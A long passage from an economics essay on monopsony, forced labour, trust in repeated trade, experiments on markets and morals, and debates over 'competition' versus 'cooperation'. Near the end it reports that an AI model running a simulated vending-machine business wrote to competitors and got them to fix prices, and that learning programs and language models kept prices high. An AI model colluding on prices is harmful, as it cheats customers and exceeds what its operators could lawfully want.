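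Employers can hold wages down without colluding and without being the only firm in town. Suppose a pencil factory employs ten packers at 15 an hour, and each adds 20 an hour to its income. To attract an eleventh, it would have to offer 15.50 and raise the other ten to the same wage. The new packer would add 20 an hour to income but 20.50 to the wage bill, 15.50 for her own wage and 5 for the raises. So the factory stays at ten packers and pays each 5 an hour less than they add. Economists call this monopsony power. It depends on workers being slow to leave over small differences in pay, perhaps because another job would mean a longer journey or a worse boss.

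In *Monopsony in the US Labor Market* (2022), Chen Yeh, Claudia Macaluso and Brad Hershbein estimated that workers at the average American manufacturing plant receive about 65 cents of each extra dollar they bring in. Using tax records covering most of the American economy, Thibaut Lamadon, Magne Mogstad and Bradley Setzler found in another 2022 paper that the average worker would take a pay cut of about 13 percent to stay with her employer, and that workers and firms share the gains from their relationship fairly evenly. Those results suggest that employers have a milder kind of power. All such estimates depend on their models, and none implies that the typical worker is desperate.

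An employer can have power over workers even when they have many other employers to choose from. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where thousands of people and firms offer small online tasks, a worker can change employers in seconds. Yet in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (2020), Arindrajit Dube and colleagues estimated that an employer who cut the pay for a task by 10 percent would lose only about 1 percent of the labour offered to it.

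Employers sometimes agree not to compete, as the Hollywood studios did. Alan Krueger and Orley Ashenfelter found that, in 2016, 58 percent of major American franchise chains had contracts that stopped their outlets from hiring one another's staff. From 2018 the attorney general of Washington State pressed the chains to drop these clauses. Brian Callaci and colleagues later estimated that this raised pay in the chains' job advertisements by about 6 percent and the pay workers reported by about 4 percent. These findings are good evidence for Friedman's view that competition protects workers, but also evidence that private contracts most workers had never seen left many of them with less protection than he supposed.

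### People whom someone does force

Some workers can't leave at all. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, counts work as forced if someone exacts it "under the menace of any penalty" and the worker didn't offer to do it voluntarily. In *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (2022), the ILO and its partners estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour on any given day in 2021. States imposed 3.9 million of these cases, for instance through prison labour. Another 6.3 million people were in forced commercial sexual exploitation, and the remaining 17.3 million worked for private employers in industries such as construction, manufacturing, farming and domestic service.

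The total is uncertain because people in forced labour are hard to survey, but it is less than 1 percent of the world's workers. Still, a pencil has an enormous number of contributors if we count as Read does and include the people who picked the loggers' coffee. It would be surprising if none of them were forced. Most people in such a chain are not forced, but the claim that no one is forced is false as a general rule.

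The ILO's account of how employers force people to work also bears on the argument about alternatives. The most common method was to withhold wages, so that workers stayed for fear of losing what they had already earned. This is a plain breach of contract, which Friedman and Nozick would both condemn. The next most common method, which affected about one in five, was to threaten vulnerable workers with dismissal. An ordinary employer may lawfully make the same threat to someone with other prospects, but the ILO treats it as coercive when the worker has no alternative. Its figure therefore includes some of the cases that philosophers argue about.

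Forced labour breaks Friedman's conditions, so it doesn't refute his claim about markets that meet them. But it is a problem for his praise of how little buyers need to know. Just as buyers don't know who grew their wheat, they don't know whether the person who picked their coffee was free to quit. They can't tell from the price, and if forced labour makes the coffee cheaper, they will buy more of it.

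### The state's part in the pencil

Read wrote that no one was "dictating or forcibly directing" the countless actions that produce a pencil. The Australian economist John Quiggin disputes this picture in *I Pencil: A product of the mixed economy* (2011). He says the cedar probably came from a forest managed by the US Forest Service or a similar agency. The federal government had taken charge of such forests from the late nineteenth century because it doubted that private owners would leave enough timber for later generations. Most of the pencil's makers had learned to read in public schools. The logs travelled on a railway network that Congress had helped to create, and the eighteenth-century inventor of the modern pencil lead had a patent, a temporary monopoly granted by the state. Eberhard Faber later became part of a corporation in which managers direct the work of over 20,000 employees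 and shareholders have limited liability under the law.

A commenter replied that Read never denied that government provides the background in which the invisible hand works. This is a reasonable defence of Read's central point, but state forests and schools were more than background. They supplied the pencil's wood and much of its makers' skill, and officials had planned them decades in advance.

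Even so, no official planned the pencil. The people who set aside the forests and ran the schools weren't trying to produce pencils. Quiggin agrees with Read that markets can organise very complex production, to an extent that might seem miraculous. He denies only that they do it alone or always do it best. So his examples don't refute the claim that nobody commands the whole process. That claim has much better support than anything else "cooperation without coercion" might mean.

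His examples do add to the force in the background. Taxpayers had to fund the schools, and loggers needed permission to enter the forests. The law that launched the transcontinental railway in 1862 committed the government to extinguish Native American titles to land along the route. Nozick's defence of a worker's limited options assumed that the owners had acquired their property justly, and he accepted that past injustices in acquisition would need correcting. Nobody has corrected those injustices for much of the land involved in producing the pencil.

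## Can self-interest sustain cooperation without goodwill?

Most traders welcome at least one part of the force behind the market, because it deters others from cheating them. They hardly need it in a shop. Suppose a good costs the seller 6, is worth 10 to the buyer, and sells for 8. In a shop, the buyer can inspect the good and the seller can count the money. But if they live in different towns and agree to post the money and the good on the same day, neither can tell what the other has sent until it arrives. The seller makes the good to order, so he saves 6 if he sends an empty box.

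| | The seller sends the good | The seller sends an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer sends 8 | Each gains 2 | The buyer loses 8, the seller gains 8 |
| The buyer sends nothing | The buyer gains 10, the seller loses 6 | Nobody gains or loses |

If the seller is honest, the buyer gains 2 by paying and 10 by not paying. If he cheats, she loses 8 by paying and nothing by not paying. Whatever the other does, cheating leaves the buyer 8 better off, because she keeps the price, and the seller 6 better off, because he saves the cost of the good. Two people who care only about what they get from this sale will therefore both cheat and gain nothing, though each would have gained 2 if both had been honest. So the sale by post is a social dilemma, and people who complete it honestly pass the temptation test, which the sale across the counter failed.

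In practice one side usually goes first. If the buyer pays in advance, the seller can still cheat her. If she thinks he cares only about the money, she will keep her 8 and the trade won't happen.

The economist Kenneth Arrow wrote in *Gifts and Exchanges* (1972) that "virtually every commercial transaction has within itself an element of trust", and that this is certainly true of any transaction that takes time. In *The Limits of Organization* (1974), he described trust as a lubricant that saves people a lot of trouble but that they can't easily buy, because someone who has to pay for another person's trustworthiness already doubts it. If Arrow was right, trade needs honesty that no single sale rewards, and it isn't obvious that self-interest can produce it.

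### When honesty pays

Self-interested people have a reason to be honest if they expect to trade again. Suppose the same buyer and seller can trade every month, and any cheating ends the relationship. Let *d* be the weight each gives to the next sale compared with this one. If *d* is 0.9, a gain of 2 next month is worth 1.8 today. People give the next sale less weight if they are impatient, or if it might not happen because one of them could move away or go out of business.

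A buyer who stays honest with an honest seller gets 2 now, 2*d* from the next sale, 2*d*² from the one after that, and so on, for a total of 2/(1 − *d*). If she cheats, she gets 10 now and nothing later. She therefore gains at least as much from honesty if 2/(1 − *d*) is at least 10, which requires a *d* of at least 0.8. The seller can get only 8 by cheating, so he gains at least as much from honesty if *d* is at least 0.75. If neither is impatient, a *d* of 0.8 means that each sale has an 80 percent chance of leading to another. They can then expect five sales on average, which would give the buyer a total of 10, the same as she would get by cheating.

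The price affects how high *d* must be. At 9.50 the buyer gains only 0.50 from each sale, so honesty is in her interest only if *d* is at least 0.95, which means expecting about twenty sales. At 6.50 the seller gains only 0.50 and needs a *d* of about 0.92. At 7.75, a *d* of 0.775 is enough for both. So traders who rely on repeat business have a selfish reason to leave each other a decent share of the gain. They end up close to Bruni and Sugden's partners, who settle on an obviously fair price out of goodwill.

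None of this guarantees that they will be honest. If each expects the other to cheat every month, each does best by cheating too, so both expectations come true. Even two very patient people therefore need some confidence in each other to start cooperating.

They also must not know which sale will be their last. Suppose both know it will be the tenth. Neither has anything to lose by cheating in that sale, so both will. Honesty in the ninth sale then can't earn them an honest tenth, so they will cheat in the ninth as well, and so on back to the first. This argument assumes that both are purely self-interested, that each knows this about the other, and that they can follow the reasoning all the way back. Real people often don't fit those assumptions, so the argument may not hold for them.

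### Courts and reputations

Courts can make honesty profitable even if they work rather badly. Suppose a seller has an even chance of recovering his 8 from a buyer who hasn't paid. Cheating then brings the buyer 6 on average instead of 10, so she does better by paying if *d* is at least two-thirds, or if she expects at least three sales, rather than the five needed without a court. Courts also help people who will never deal with each other again, as long as the penalties are large enough. A court that catches half of those who don't pay has to charge each of them 16, twice the price, to remove the temptation completely.

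But few people will sue over 8. A judge can find out whether the buyer paid, but may not be able to tell whether the seller used the good glue he promised. Courts also depend on judges who won't take bribes and witnesses who tell the truth. If everyone in the courtroom were purely self-interested, someone would have to monitor the judge, and someone else would have to monitor that person.

A reputation protects customers who buy only once. Suppose the seller finds ten new customers a month, who all read earlier customers' reviews of him. If he cheats one of them, he saves 6 but loses a business that earns him 20 a month, which is worthwhile only if he cares very little about the future. If he cheats all ten in the same month, however, he saves 60, and honesty pays only if *d* is at least 0.75, as with a single regular customer. Some online sellers build up good reviews over a year or two,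 then take a month's orders, send nothing and disappear.

Reputations also do little good where news spreads poorly, where cheats can change their names, or where customers never find out anything was wrong. Repeat business has a similar weakness, since customers leave a dishonest mechanic only if they realise their car didn't need the repair.

Sometimes courts, reputation and repeat business all fail to keep a seller honest. A woman who is about to emigrate sells her car for cash to a stranger, knowing that the gearbox will break within weeks. He will never buy from her again, nobody in her new country will hear about the sale, and he would struggle to prove what she knew, even if he could afford to sue her abroad. If she tells him about the gearbox, it is probably because she thinks she ought to.

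Self-interest also fails to protect people who aren't part of the trade. Cedar suppliers who are honest with their customers may still let soil wash into the river, because the customers have no selfish reason to stop buying. The prospect of future dealings can even help sellers do harm, for instance by giving cartel members a reason to keep to the price they have fixed.

### Trading without a judge

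In ordinary trade, the law, the hope of more business and conscience usually operate together, so it is hard to tell how much honesty comes from each. Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004), in *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, separated them in a laboratory in Zurich. Each of their markets had seven buyers and ten sellers, all students, who traded for 15 rounds. A buyer offered a price and asked for a certain quality, from 1 to 10. The seller who accepted received that price whatever quality they then chose to deliver. Each point of quality was worth 10 to the buyer, while the seller's cost rose from nothing at the lowest quality to 18 at the highest. A trade at the highest quality therefore created a combined gain of 82, compared with 10 at the lowest.

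In some markets the computer forced sellers to deliver the quality they had agreed to. In others sellers could deliver any quality, but everyone kept the same identification number, so buyers could return to a seller who had treated them well. In the remaining markets nobody enforced quality and the numbers changed every round, so people were always dealing with strangers.

| | Average quality | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Share of trades that were one-off |
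|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced quality | 9.3 | 60 | 17 | 89% |
| No enforcement, known partners | 6.9 | 29 | 29 | 38% |
| No enforcement, strangers | 3.3 | 9 | 21 | 92% |

Without enforcement, people who could recognise one another achieved a total gain of 58 per trade, about three-quarters of the 77 achieved with enforcement and nearly twice the gain among strangers. They did this by forming pairs. Most trades began with a private offer to a particular seller, and buyers were much more likely to renew an offer to a seller who had delivered good quality. When the computer enforced quality, hardly anyone stayed with the same partner.

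Buyers and sellers also divided the gain differently with and without enforcement. With enforcement, sellers had to compete for too few buyers, who took most of the gain. Without it, known partners split the gain equally on average, and sellers earned more than under enforcement. This may be because, as in the calculation for the sale by post, a buyer who can't force the seller to be honest has to leave him enough to make the relationship worth keeping.

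### How many fair people it takes

Self-interest alone does not fully explain these results. Everyone in the experiment knew that the fifteenth round would be the last. If they had all been purely self-interested, and had known this about each other, quality should have been 1 in every round, whether or not they could recognise their partners. Even among strangers it averaged 3.3. Those sellers had no future business to protect, so some of them must have returned a good price with good quality because they thought it fair, as workers sometimes do in experiments with gift wages.

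Not all of them were like this. Brown, Falk and Fehr (2011), in *Competition and Relational Contracts*, sorted the sellers in these markets of strangers by how much of the gain they passed on to their buyers. About 40 percent gave the buyer at least 30 percent of it, while 17 percent gave less than a tenth. (The article's text puts the first figure at 60 percent, but that appears to be the share of sellers who gave *less* than 30 percent.)

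David Kreps and three other economists explained in 1982 how a few fair people can change the behaviour of everyone else. In the earlier example of the sale by post, suppose the buyer pays in advance and the number of sales to come is known. She can't tell an honest seller from a selfish one. At the last sale she gains 2 if he is honest and loses 8 if he isn't, so she should pay only if she is at least 80 percent sure of him. With two sales left she can be less sure, because a selfish seller may deliver the first time so that she will pay him again. In a simple version of the theory, she needs to be only 64 percent sure, which is 80 percent of 80 percent, and the figure falls by a fifth with each additional sale. With ten sales left, about 11 percent is enough. A small minority of honest sellers can therefore give selfish ones a reason to behave honestly until near the end.

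The Zurich students behaved roughly as this theory predicts. Quality rose gradually among known partners, then dropped in the last few rounds, when a good reputation was no longer worth much. It didn't drop among strangers, who never had a reputation to lose. Some students may not have reasoned backwards through 15 rounds, which would also produce honesty early on and cheating at the end. But that wouldn't explain the generous quality among strangers. The most likely explanation is that some people were fair, and that the prospect of more business led selfish people to imitate them.

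Fear of unemployment may also have contributed. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, buyers represented firms and sellers represented workers, and three of the ten workers had to go without a job in every round. The researchers then ran new markets with ten firms and seven workers, so anyone who lost a job could quickly find another. Workers now turned down 28 percent of their firms' offers to renew a contract, compared with 2 percent before, and long relationships became rarer. Yet average effort among known partners was 6.7, almost the same as the earlier 6.9. Firms had to pay much higher wages, and fair-minded workers responded by doing more. Firms therefore don't need the threat of unemployment to get good work, so cooperation at work need not rest on workers' lack of alternatives.

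Other economists have repeated the basic result. In *Institutions and Contract Enforcement*, a similar market ran for 18 rounds and again produced high effort, mainly in long relationships in which firms dropped workers who performed badly. But economists who ran comparable games with university students in Ghana found no evidence that employers and workers built such relationships, and some of the workers made very little effort. People seem to need a shared expectation that good conduct will bring further business, and students in Zurich may already have had one.

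### Better contracts can make trust more important

Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *The Complementarity Between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, found that over much of the range of court strength, trust mattered more where courts were stronger. They used a market much like the one in Zurich, but first showed employers real examples of how workers had behaved in earlier sessions. Some employers saw trustworthy workers and others saw untrustworthy ones, so they started with different beliefs about people who were much the same.

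In the weakest legal setting, employers met a stranger each round and could promise one wage but pay another. They mostly promised a lot and paid very little. Workers soon noticed, and even the fair-minded ones made little effort. It made no difference whether the employers had started out trusting. When employers had to pay what they had promised, the trusting ones offered higher wages at first, but too few workers responded well enough to make this profitable, and these employers slowly reduced their offers. Trust had a large effect that lasted until near the end only when employers could also recognise workers and see their past performance.

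In that third setting, employers' expectations were self-confirming, whether they trusted workers or not. Trusting employers offered good wages, learned which workers worked hard in return, and kept them. Distrustful employers offered low wages from the start, got little effort, and so never learned which workers would have repaid better wages. Both had the same means of rewarding good workers, but only the trusting employers used them.

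Bartling and colleagues define trust as a belief that others are trustworthy, which is different from goodwill towards them. A selfish employer can still trust her workers. But trust benefited employers only because some workers returned good treatment when they could have taken advantage of it. So a country that reforms its courts may gain little if people still expect the worst of each other, and a campaign for honesty may achieve little where nobody can enforce a promise. Perfectly enforceable contracts would make trust unnecessary, but hardly any real contracts come close.

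### Whether markets use up goodwill or build it

If trade depends on a minority of fair people, it matters whether trading makes people more or less fair. *Where to look for the morals in markets?* recounts that Adam Smith expected markets to civilise people, while Karl Marx and the American economist Thorstein Veblen expected them to bring out the worst. Arrow thought it wise to leave most things to prices and save "the scarce resources of altruistic motivation" for cases in which prices don't work. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012) that generosity is more like a muscle, which weakens without use.

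Some of the best evidence for Smith comes from small societies. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich and colleagues, 2010) reports experiments with 2,148 people in 15 populations in Africa, Asia, the Americas and the Pacific. The researchers measured each community's involvement in markets by the share of calories its households bought rather than grew, hunted or fished. The Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, bought none of their food, while people in Accra, Ghana, and in rural Missouri bought all of it.

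In the researchers' simplest game, one person divides a day's local wage with an anonymous stranger, who has no say. A purely self-interested person would keep everything. Average gifts ranged from 26 to 47 percent of the money across the populations, and people in communities that bought more of their food generally gave more. The researchers estimate that people in a community that buys all its food give about 17 percentage points more than people in one that buys none. They found smaller differences in the same direction in two other games, in which somebody could punish a low offer.

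The Au and the Sursurunga, two peoples in Papua New Guinea, were exceptions because they bought little of their food but gave generously. The researchers had added the Sursurunga partly because the Au had puzzled them in an earlier round of experiments. Christians and Muslims also tended to give more than followers of local religions, but the researchers regard this as tentative because so few people in their samples followed a local religion.

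Henrich and colleagues also found that people in larger communities were more willing to give up money to punish a stingy offer. They think this is because reputation quickly becomes less effective as a community grows. In a camp of 40 people everybody knows who cheats, but in a town of several thousand a cheat can usually find someone who hasn't heard. If enough people are willing to punish unfairness at their own expense, cheating becomes risky again. Such punishment is rather like goodwill towards strangers, since the punisher gets little back.

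The link between markets and fairness is reasonably strong, but it doesn't prove that markets make people fair. People who already treat strangers decently may find it easier to trade with them, and so rely on markets more. Henrich and colleagues themselves suggest that markets, religions and norms of fairness developed together over thousands of years. The comparison also covers only 15 populations, which differ in many ways besides where they get their food.

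Other studies in the field mostly agree. *Market interactions, trust and reciprocity*, a 2020 article reviewing several of them, reports that Jean Ensminger found that people with more exposure to markets made larger offers, while David Tracer found only weak support for the link.

More recent studies compare people who have more in common. In *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making* (2023), Gustav Agneman and Esther Chevrot-Bianco studied 543 people in 13 villages in Greenland, where some villagers live largely by hunting and fishing for their own use, while others work for wages or sell what they catch. Participants could break a rule for their own gain without anyone knowing. Those who took part in markets were more honest towards anonymous strangers than those who didn't. They were also about as honest towards strangers as towards fellow villagers, whereas the others were more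 honest towards fellow villagers. Since the study compares people within the same villages, differences between societies can't explain the result. But nobody assigned occupations at random, so the more honest villagers may have chosen to work in the market.

In *Market Exposure, Civic Values, and Rules*, Devesh Rustagi used market locations in rural Ethiopia to compare people with different exposure to markets, and found that exposure strengthened civic values. This approach reduces the bias that arises because people choose their own occupations. But it works only if the places that got a market weren't already more honest or better governed, which is hard to confirm.

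### The price of a mouse

The best-known evidence on the other side is an experiment that Armin Falk and Nora Szech published in *Science* in 2013. They had some participants choose between receiving 10 euros and saving the life of a healthy young mouse, which the experimenters had killed if the participant took the money. The mice were left over from laboratories that would otherwise have killed all of them, so the experiment saved many of them. About 46 percent of the people who faced this choice alone took the money.

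Other participants met in markets. In the smaller markets, a seller was responsible for a mouse and a buyer had 20 euros. If they agreed on a price, they divided the money and the mouse died. About 72 percent of these sellers were willing to trade for 10 euros or less. In larger markets, with seven buyers and nine sellers, the figure was about 76 percent, and prices fell as trading went on. When Falk and Szech repeated the comparison with an ordinary good, the market made little difference. The study's news release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), concluded that markets reduce moral concerns and compared the participants to shoppers who object to child labour but look for the cheapest clothes.

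Falk and Szech decided at random who would trade and who would choose alone, so the difference can't come from the kind of people who take part in markets. Something about the situation changed what people did, but several of its features could be responsible. A seller who refused to trade lost money and made the buyer lose money too, so a considerate person had a new reason to sell. The larger market had more sellers than buyers, so if one seller refused, the buyer might trade with another, and a different mouse would die. And anyone who saw other people trading might conclude that it was acceptable.

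In *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, the economists Breyer and Weimann (2013) called it unfounded to claim that the experiment shows markets eroding morals, and argued that the results should be read in exactly the opposite way. Their conclusion seems too strong. Real markets also spread responsibility among many people and let each think that somebody else would have made the sale anyway. If this makes people readier to cause harm, it is a real effect of markets, not just a flaw in the experiment.

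It is less clear that anyone's values changed, because the experiment measured what people did during the market, not whether they cared less about mice afterward. Falling prices are also weak evidence of declining morals, because a price depends on the people willing to trade. If seven of nine sellers will sell cheaply, the two who refuse at any price don't affect the price.

### Forty-five ways to ask the question

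Experimenters testing whether competition affects morals must decide what counts as competition and as moral behaviour, and others could reasonably choose differently. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) tried to find out how much these choices matter. They invited research teams to design online experiments on competition and morals, randomly selected 45 of the proposals, and ran them at the same time. They randomly assigned each of the 18,123 participants to an experiment and to either face competition or not.

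In one design, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores, and those in the competitive group got a bonus for reporting more correct answers than a rival. The researchers measured how much people exaggerated their scores. In another, people moved sliders, with a £10 prize for the best of 25 in the competitive group. They then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. In a third, the only prizes were symbolic medals, and afterwards people could pay a little to add to or subtract from other participants' money.

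On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by a little under a tenth of a standard deviation. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had competed would have behaved worse roughly 52 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Results varied across designs much more than the average effect suggests. Four designs gave clear evidence of harm and one gave clear evidence of improvement. The spread implies that competition would slightly improve behaviour in roughly three out of ten such designs. The half of the designs that the teams rated most highly gave no good evidence of an effect either way.

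So we can learn little about markets in general from a single experiment on this question, however careful. Huber and colleagues make this point about Falk and Szech, who tested whether markets erode moral values using one very particular kind of trade. Huber and colleagues' own study is also limited, because it took place entirely online, among strangers, and for small sums. In a few designs, more people dropped out of one group than the other, and the average effect is even smaller without those designs.

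This research also tests contests rather than trade. A person competing to move the most sliders is more like one of Hussain's rivals than a baker's customer. In a contest, one person's gain is another's loss, and several of the experiments directly rewarded cheating, whereas a baker who cheats loses a customer. The two experiences probably teach people different things.

This difference explains much of why the evidence seems to conflict. The studies in small societies, Greenland and Ethiopia reflect years of ordinary life, in which people who treat strangers badly lose business and children grow up watching how their parents trade. Falk and Szech's participants took part for less than an afternoon, and letting a mouse die wouldn't lose them any future business. The studies also differ in who stands to lose. In Henrich's games a participant divides money with another person, as two traders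 do, whereas the mouse had no part in the bargain and couldn't refuse it.

Someone can therefore learn from the market to be fair to the people she deals with and still give little thought to anyone else. A coffee merchant may pay his bills on time, describe his beans accurately and refund unhappy customers without argument. He has good selfish reasons to do all this, and after thirty years he may do it out of habit. But his honesty towards his customers doesn't help the people who picked the beans if they weren't free to leave.

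## Does economics undervalue cooperation?

Paul Rubin and Peter Turchin both complain that economists neglect cooperation, but they mean nearly opposite things. Rubin, an American economist who admires markets, thinks his colleagues hide the cooperation in trade by talking so much about competition. Turchin, who studies how large societies evolved, thinks economists expect self-interest to produce cooperation that it can't produce. Rubin would keep economic theory but describe it in different words, while Turchin would care less about the wording than about changing the theory's assumptions about people.

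### Competing for the right to cooperate

Rubin (2014), in *Emporiophobia (Fear of Markets)*, reports that a sample of introductory textbooks mentioned competition eight times as often as cooperation on average. The ratio varied a lot. According to Binder (2014), an economist who discussed the article on her blog, it was lowest in Paul Krugman and Robin Wells's textbook, at 4.45, and highest in Robert Frank and Ben Bernanke's, at 20.43. (Frank also ran one of the best-known experiments on whether economics students cooperate less than others.)

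The count shows less than it seems to. Binder notes that microeconomics textbooks usually have several chapters on types of market, such as "perfect competition" and "monopolistic competition", so the word often appears as part of a label. Cooperation also appears under other names. Gregory Mankiw's textbook, with a ratio of 5.45, lists among its basic principles that trade can make everyone better off, which is what Rubin means by cooperation. The word Binder remembers best from her first economics course is "coordination".

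Rubin prefers "cooperation" mainly because people in an economy make things and exchange them, and he considers both cooperative acts. A baker may want to ruin the baker across the street, but unless he burns down the other shop or complains to the authorities, he can do it only by selling people bread they like better. He is cooperating with his customers even though his motive is competitive. Rubin adds that even in "perfect competition", the textbook ideal, nobody competes in the ordinary sense. A wheat farmer can sell the whole crop at the going price however much the neighbours grow, and may well help them with the harvest. Competition also doesn't distinguish markets from other systems, since hunters compete for status and officials in a dictatorship compete for promotion.

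In Rubin's view, competition is a tool for choosing who trades with whom and on what terms, and the benefit comes from the trade. He says firms compete for "the right to cooperate".

Suppose a buyer values a good at 10, and one seller can make it for 6 and another for 7. The lower-cost seller can win the sale by asking 6.90. He and the buyer then gain 4 between them, whereas a sale by his rival would have created only 3, so competition has selected the better partner, as Rubin says. The buyer gains 3.10 at that price, but a seller without a rival might have held out for 9.50 and left her with 0.50. There would be no gain without the trade, but she owes most of her share to the rivalry. A textbook writer explaining prices therefore has good reason to mention competition often.

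Rubin's language also makes the losers hard to see. He describes Wal-Mart as cooperating better with shoppers, by selling them what they want very cheaply, rather than as beating up its rivals. A businessman who commented on Binder's post said his company's president had told the staff to go into competitors' "back yards" and take their customers. They did this so well that their main rival became insolvent and they bought it. The Technology Policy Institute's *Stress Cooperation, Not Competition, to Combat “Emporiophobia”* (2013) quotes Rubin as saying that the purpose of competition is not to harm competitors. That may be true of society's reason for allowing competition, but some competitors clearly have other purposes.

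Timothy Taylor, who also thinks markets are full of cooperation, worries on his blog, Conversable Economist, that economists who describe markets too purely in terms of cooperation risk sounding out of touch. He compares a chief executive receiving a large bonus with a worker who takes a minimum-wage job, apparently the only one available, before the rent is due. Both deals may pass the benefit test, but it seems odd to describe them in the same cheerful terms. Taylor would prefer that economists specify what sort of competition they approve of, since competing to offer better products is very different from competing to defraud people.

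Rubin argues that people are poor because they have little to sell, and so can't enter cooperative relationships. He thinks this is a better explanation than saying that the rich outcompeted them, and that it points towards education as the remedy. In a similar objection to his earlier one, Binder replies that exploitation happens in free markets too, and that an unrestricted market seems unlikely to provide the education. The word "cooperation" can also make people blame those who have merely been unlucky, even if "competition" makes them think too much about winners and losers. To say that someone is "unwilling or unable to cooperate successfully", as Rubin does, sounds like a criticism of their character. A roofer with a broken arm has nothing to sell this month, but nobody would normally call him uncooperative.

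### Olive oil and a Toyota

Rubin's proposal depends on his claim that when economists say "competition", other people think of sport and conclude that markets are zero-sum, meaning that one person can gain only what others lose. In *The Capitalist Paradox*, Rubin (2019) adds that human minds evolved in small groups with little trade or capital, so people see the world as zero-sum unless somebody teaches them otherwise.

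Experiments support him in part. Johnson, Zhang and Keil (2021), in *Win–win denial*, had people read about simple exchanges and judge whether each side was better or worse off afterwards. Participants often denied that both sides had gained, and they consistently thought buyers less likely to benefit than sellers. The supplement to *Win–Win Denial* (2021) gives figures for individual purchases:

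| Purchase | Both sides gain | Only the seller gains |
|---|---|---|
| Haircut, $15 | 60.5% | 19.8% |
| Shirt, $30 | 53.5% | 38.4% |
| Toyota, $33,000 | 52.3% | 39.5% |
| Bottle of olive oil, $8 | 46.5% | 34.9% |
| Chocolate bar, $2 | 46.5% | 27.9% |

Most economists would expect nearly everyone to say that both sides gain. Some of the doubters may have been right about the car, since salesmen do talk people into cars they can't afford. But people who buy olive oil probably don't regret it very often. Johnson and colleagues think people doubt that both sides gain mainly because they confuse wealth with money, so whoever ends up with the money seems to have won, and because they forget that the buyer had a reason to buy.

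This supports Rubin's claim that people underrate the gains from trade, but not his claim that the word "competition" is the cause. Nobody in these stories competes. Jenny pays $8 for olive oil at Anne's shop, and a third of the participants still think that only Anne has gained. Most of them presumably didn't learn this from an economics textbook. In *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996) say that in their teaching experience, most students begin their first economics course believing that every market transaction has a winner and a loser. If Johnson and colleagues are right about the causes, reminding people why Jenny wanted the oil may help more than calling her purchase cooperative.

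Rubin's proposal would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could describe the same market to one group as firms competing with each other and to another as firms trying to cooperate with customers, then ask both groups about tariffs or price controls. Rubin relies on word counts instead. He found 256,000 references on Google to "cutthroat competition", and 548,000 to "beneficial cooperation" compared with 16,400 to "beneficial competition". The counts show that "cooperation" has more pleasant associations, but they don't show that using the word would change anyone's mind about markets.

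The closest experiments test how people behave when a label changes. *Large Effects of Small Cues* (Snir, Levy and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which people played the same game under two names. Those who thought they were playing the "Wall Street Game" took advantage of their partners significantly more often than those playing the "Community Game". So a label can affect how people treat each other, at least for a few minutes in a laboratory. But it may not change how they judge a trade, such as whether they think Jenny paid too much for her olive oil.

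### Competitors who are friends

Rubin found almost no negative adjectives attached to "cooperation", perhaps because English has separate nouns for cooperation we dislike, such as "collusion". Yezer and colleagues pass on a reader's suggestion to replace "cooperation" with "conspiracy", which makes people who refuse to join in look much better.

Adam Smith knew how easily sellers cooperate. When people of the same trade meet, he wrote, the conversation ends in "a conspiracy against the public, or in some contrivance to raise prices". In the early 1990s the American company Archer Daniels Midland and several Asian firms fixed the world price of lysine, an additive for animal feed, while an informant secretly recorded them for the FBI. On one tape, the company's president tells a visitor from a Japanese rival that they have a saying: "our competitors are our friends and our customers are our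 enemies". The company later paid a $100 million fine for fixing the prices of lysine and citric acid.

Price-fixing is an awkward case for anyone who praises markets as cooperative. Customers get good terms from bakers largely because the bakers don't cooperate with each other on price, and governments actively try to prevent such cooperation. The US Justice Department promises immunity to the first member of a cartel who confesses, which leaves each of the others worse off for having kept quiet. Officials deliberately created this social dilemma in the hope that self-interest would break up the cartel. A commenter on Turchin's blog points out that many other institutions exist to break up harmful cooperation, including the separation of powers and laws against organised crime.

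Rubin can accommodate all this, because he calls competition essential for setting the terms on which people trade. But it is a reason for economists not to let "cooperation" replace "competition". A student who had learned only that markets are cooperative would find it hard to understand why fixing prices is a crime. (Some cooperation between rivals does help customers, as when manufacturers agree on a standard size for screws.)

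Sellers may be able to keep prices high without communicating. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three other economists let simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs couldn't communicate and nobody had told them to collude, yet they usually ended up charging well above the competitive price, and responded to price cuts with temporary price wars. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer have since found that large language models told to seek long-run profit also set high prices. In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, reported that Claude Opus 4.6, told to make as much money as it could running a simulated vending-machine business, wrote to its competitors and got them to agree on prices. Laws against cartels mostly forbid agreements, so they would cover the vending-machine case more easily than Calvano's programs, which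 had no way to communicate.

### Who inspects the inspector?

Turchin's complaint began as a reply to a letter that the economist Branko Milanovic sent him in 2016 about Turchin's book *Ultrasociety*, and Turchin published both. In Turchin's summary, Milanovic thinks people in business should pursue only their own gain, because moral rules can be built into laws and institutions that turn private interest to the public good. Turchin replies that no institutions, however good, can do this if everyone is selfish.

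His argument concerns public goods, which people contribute to at their own expense but which benefit everyone. Suppose 100 farmers live beside a river that floods. Each can contribute 10 to a flood bank, and every 10 contributed prevents 30 of damage, spread evenly among them. If all contribute, each pays 10 and saves 30. But a farmer's own contribution saves him only 0.30, so a selfish farmer will pay nothing and hope the others build the bank.

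The obvious remedy is to fine anyone who doesn't contribute. If the fine is 12, even a selfish farmer will contribute. But if the inspector who collects the fine is selfish too, a farmer can bribe him with 5 not to collect it. The farmer ends up 4.70 better off than if he had contributed, the inspector is 5 better off, and there is no flood bank. If the village appointed a second inspector to watch the first, he could be bribed too. Turchin concludes that institutions work only when enough people care about honesty and fairness for their own sake. He describes his argument as logical, not empirical, and thinks the result about public goods deserves to be called "the fundamental theorem of social sciences".

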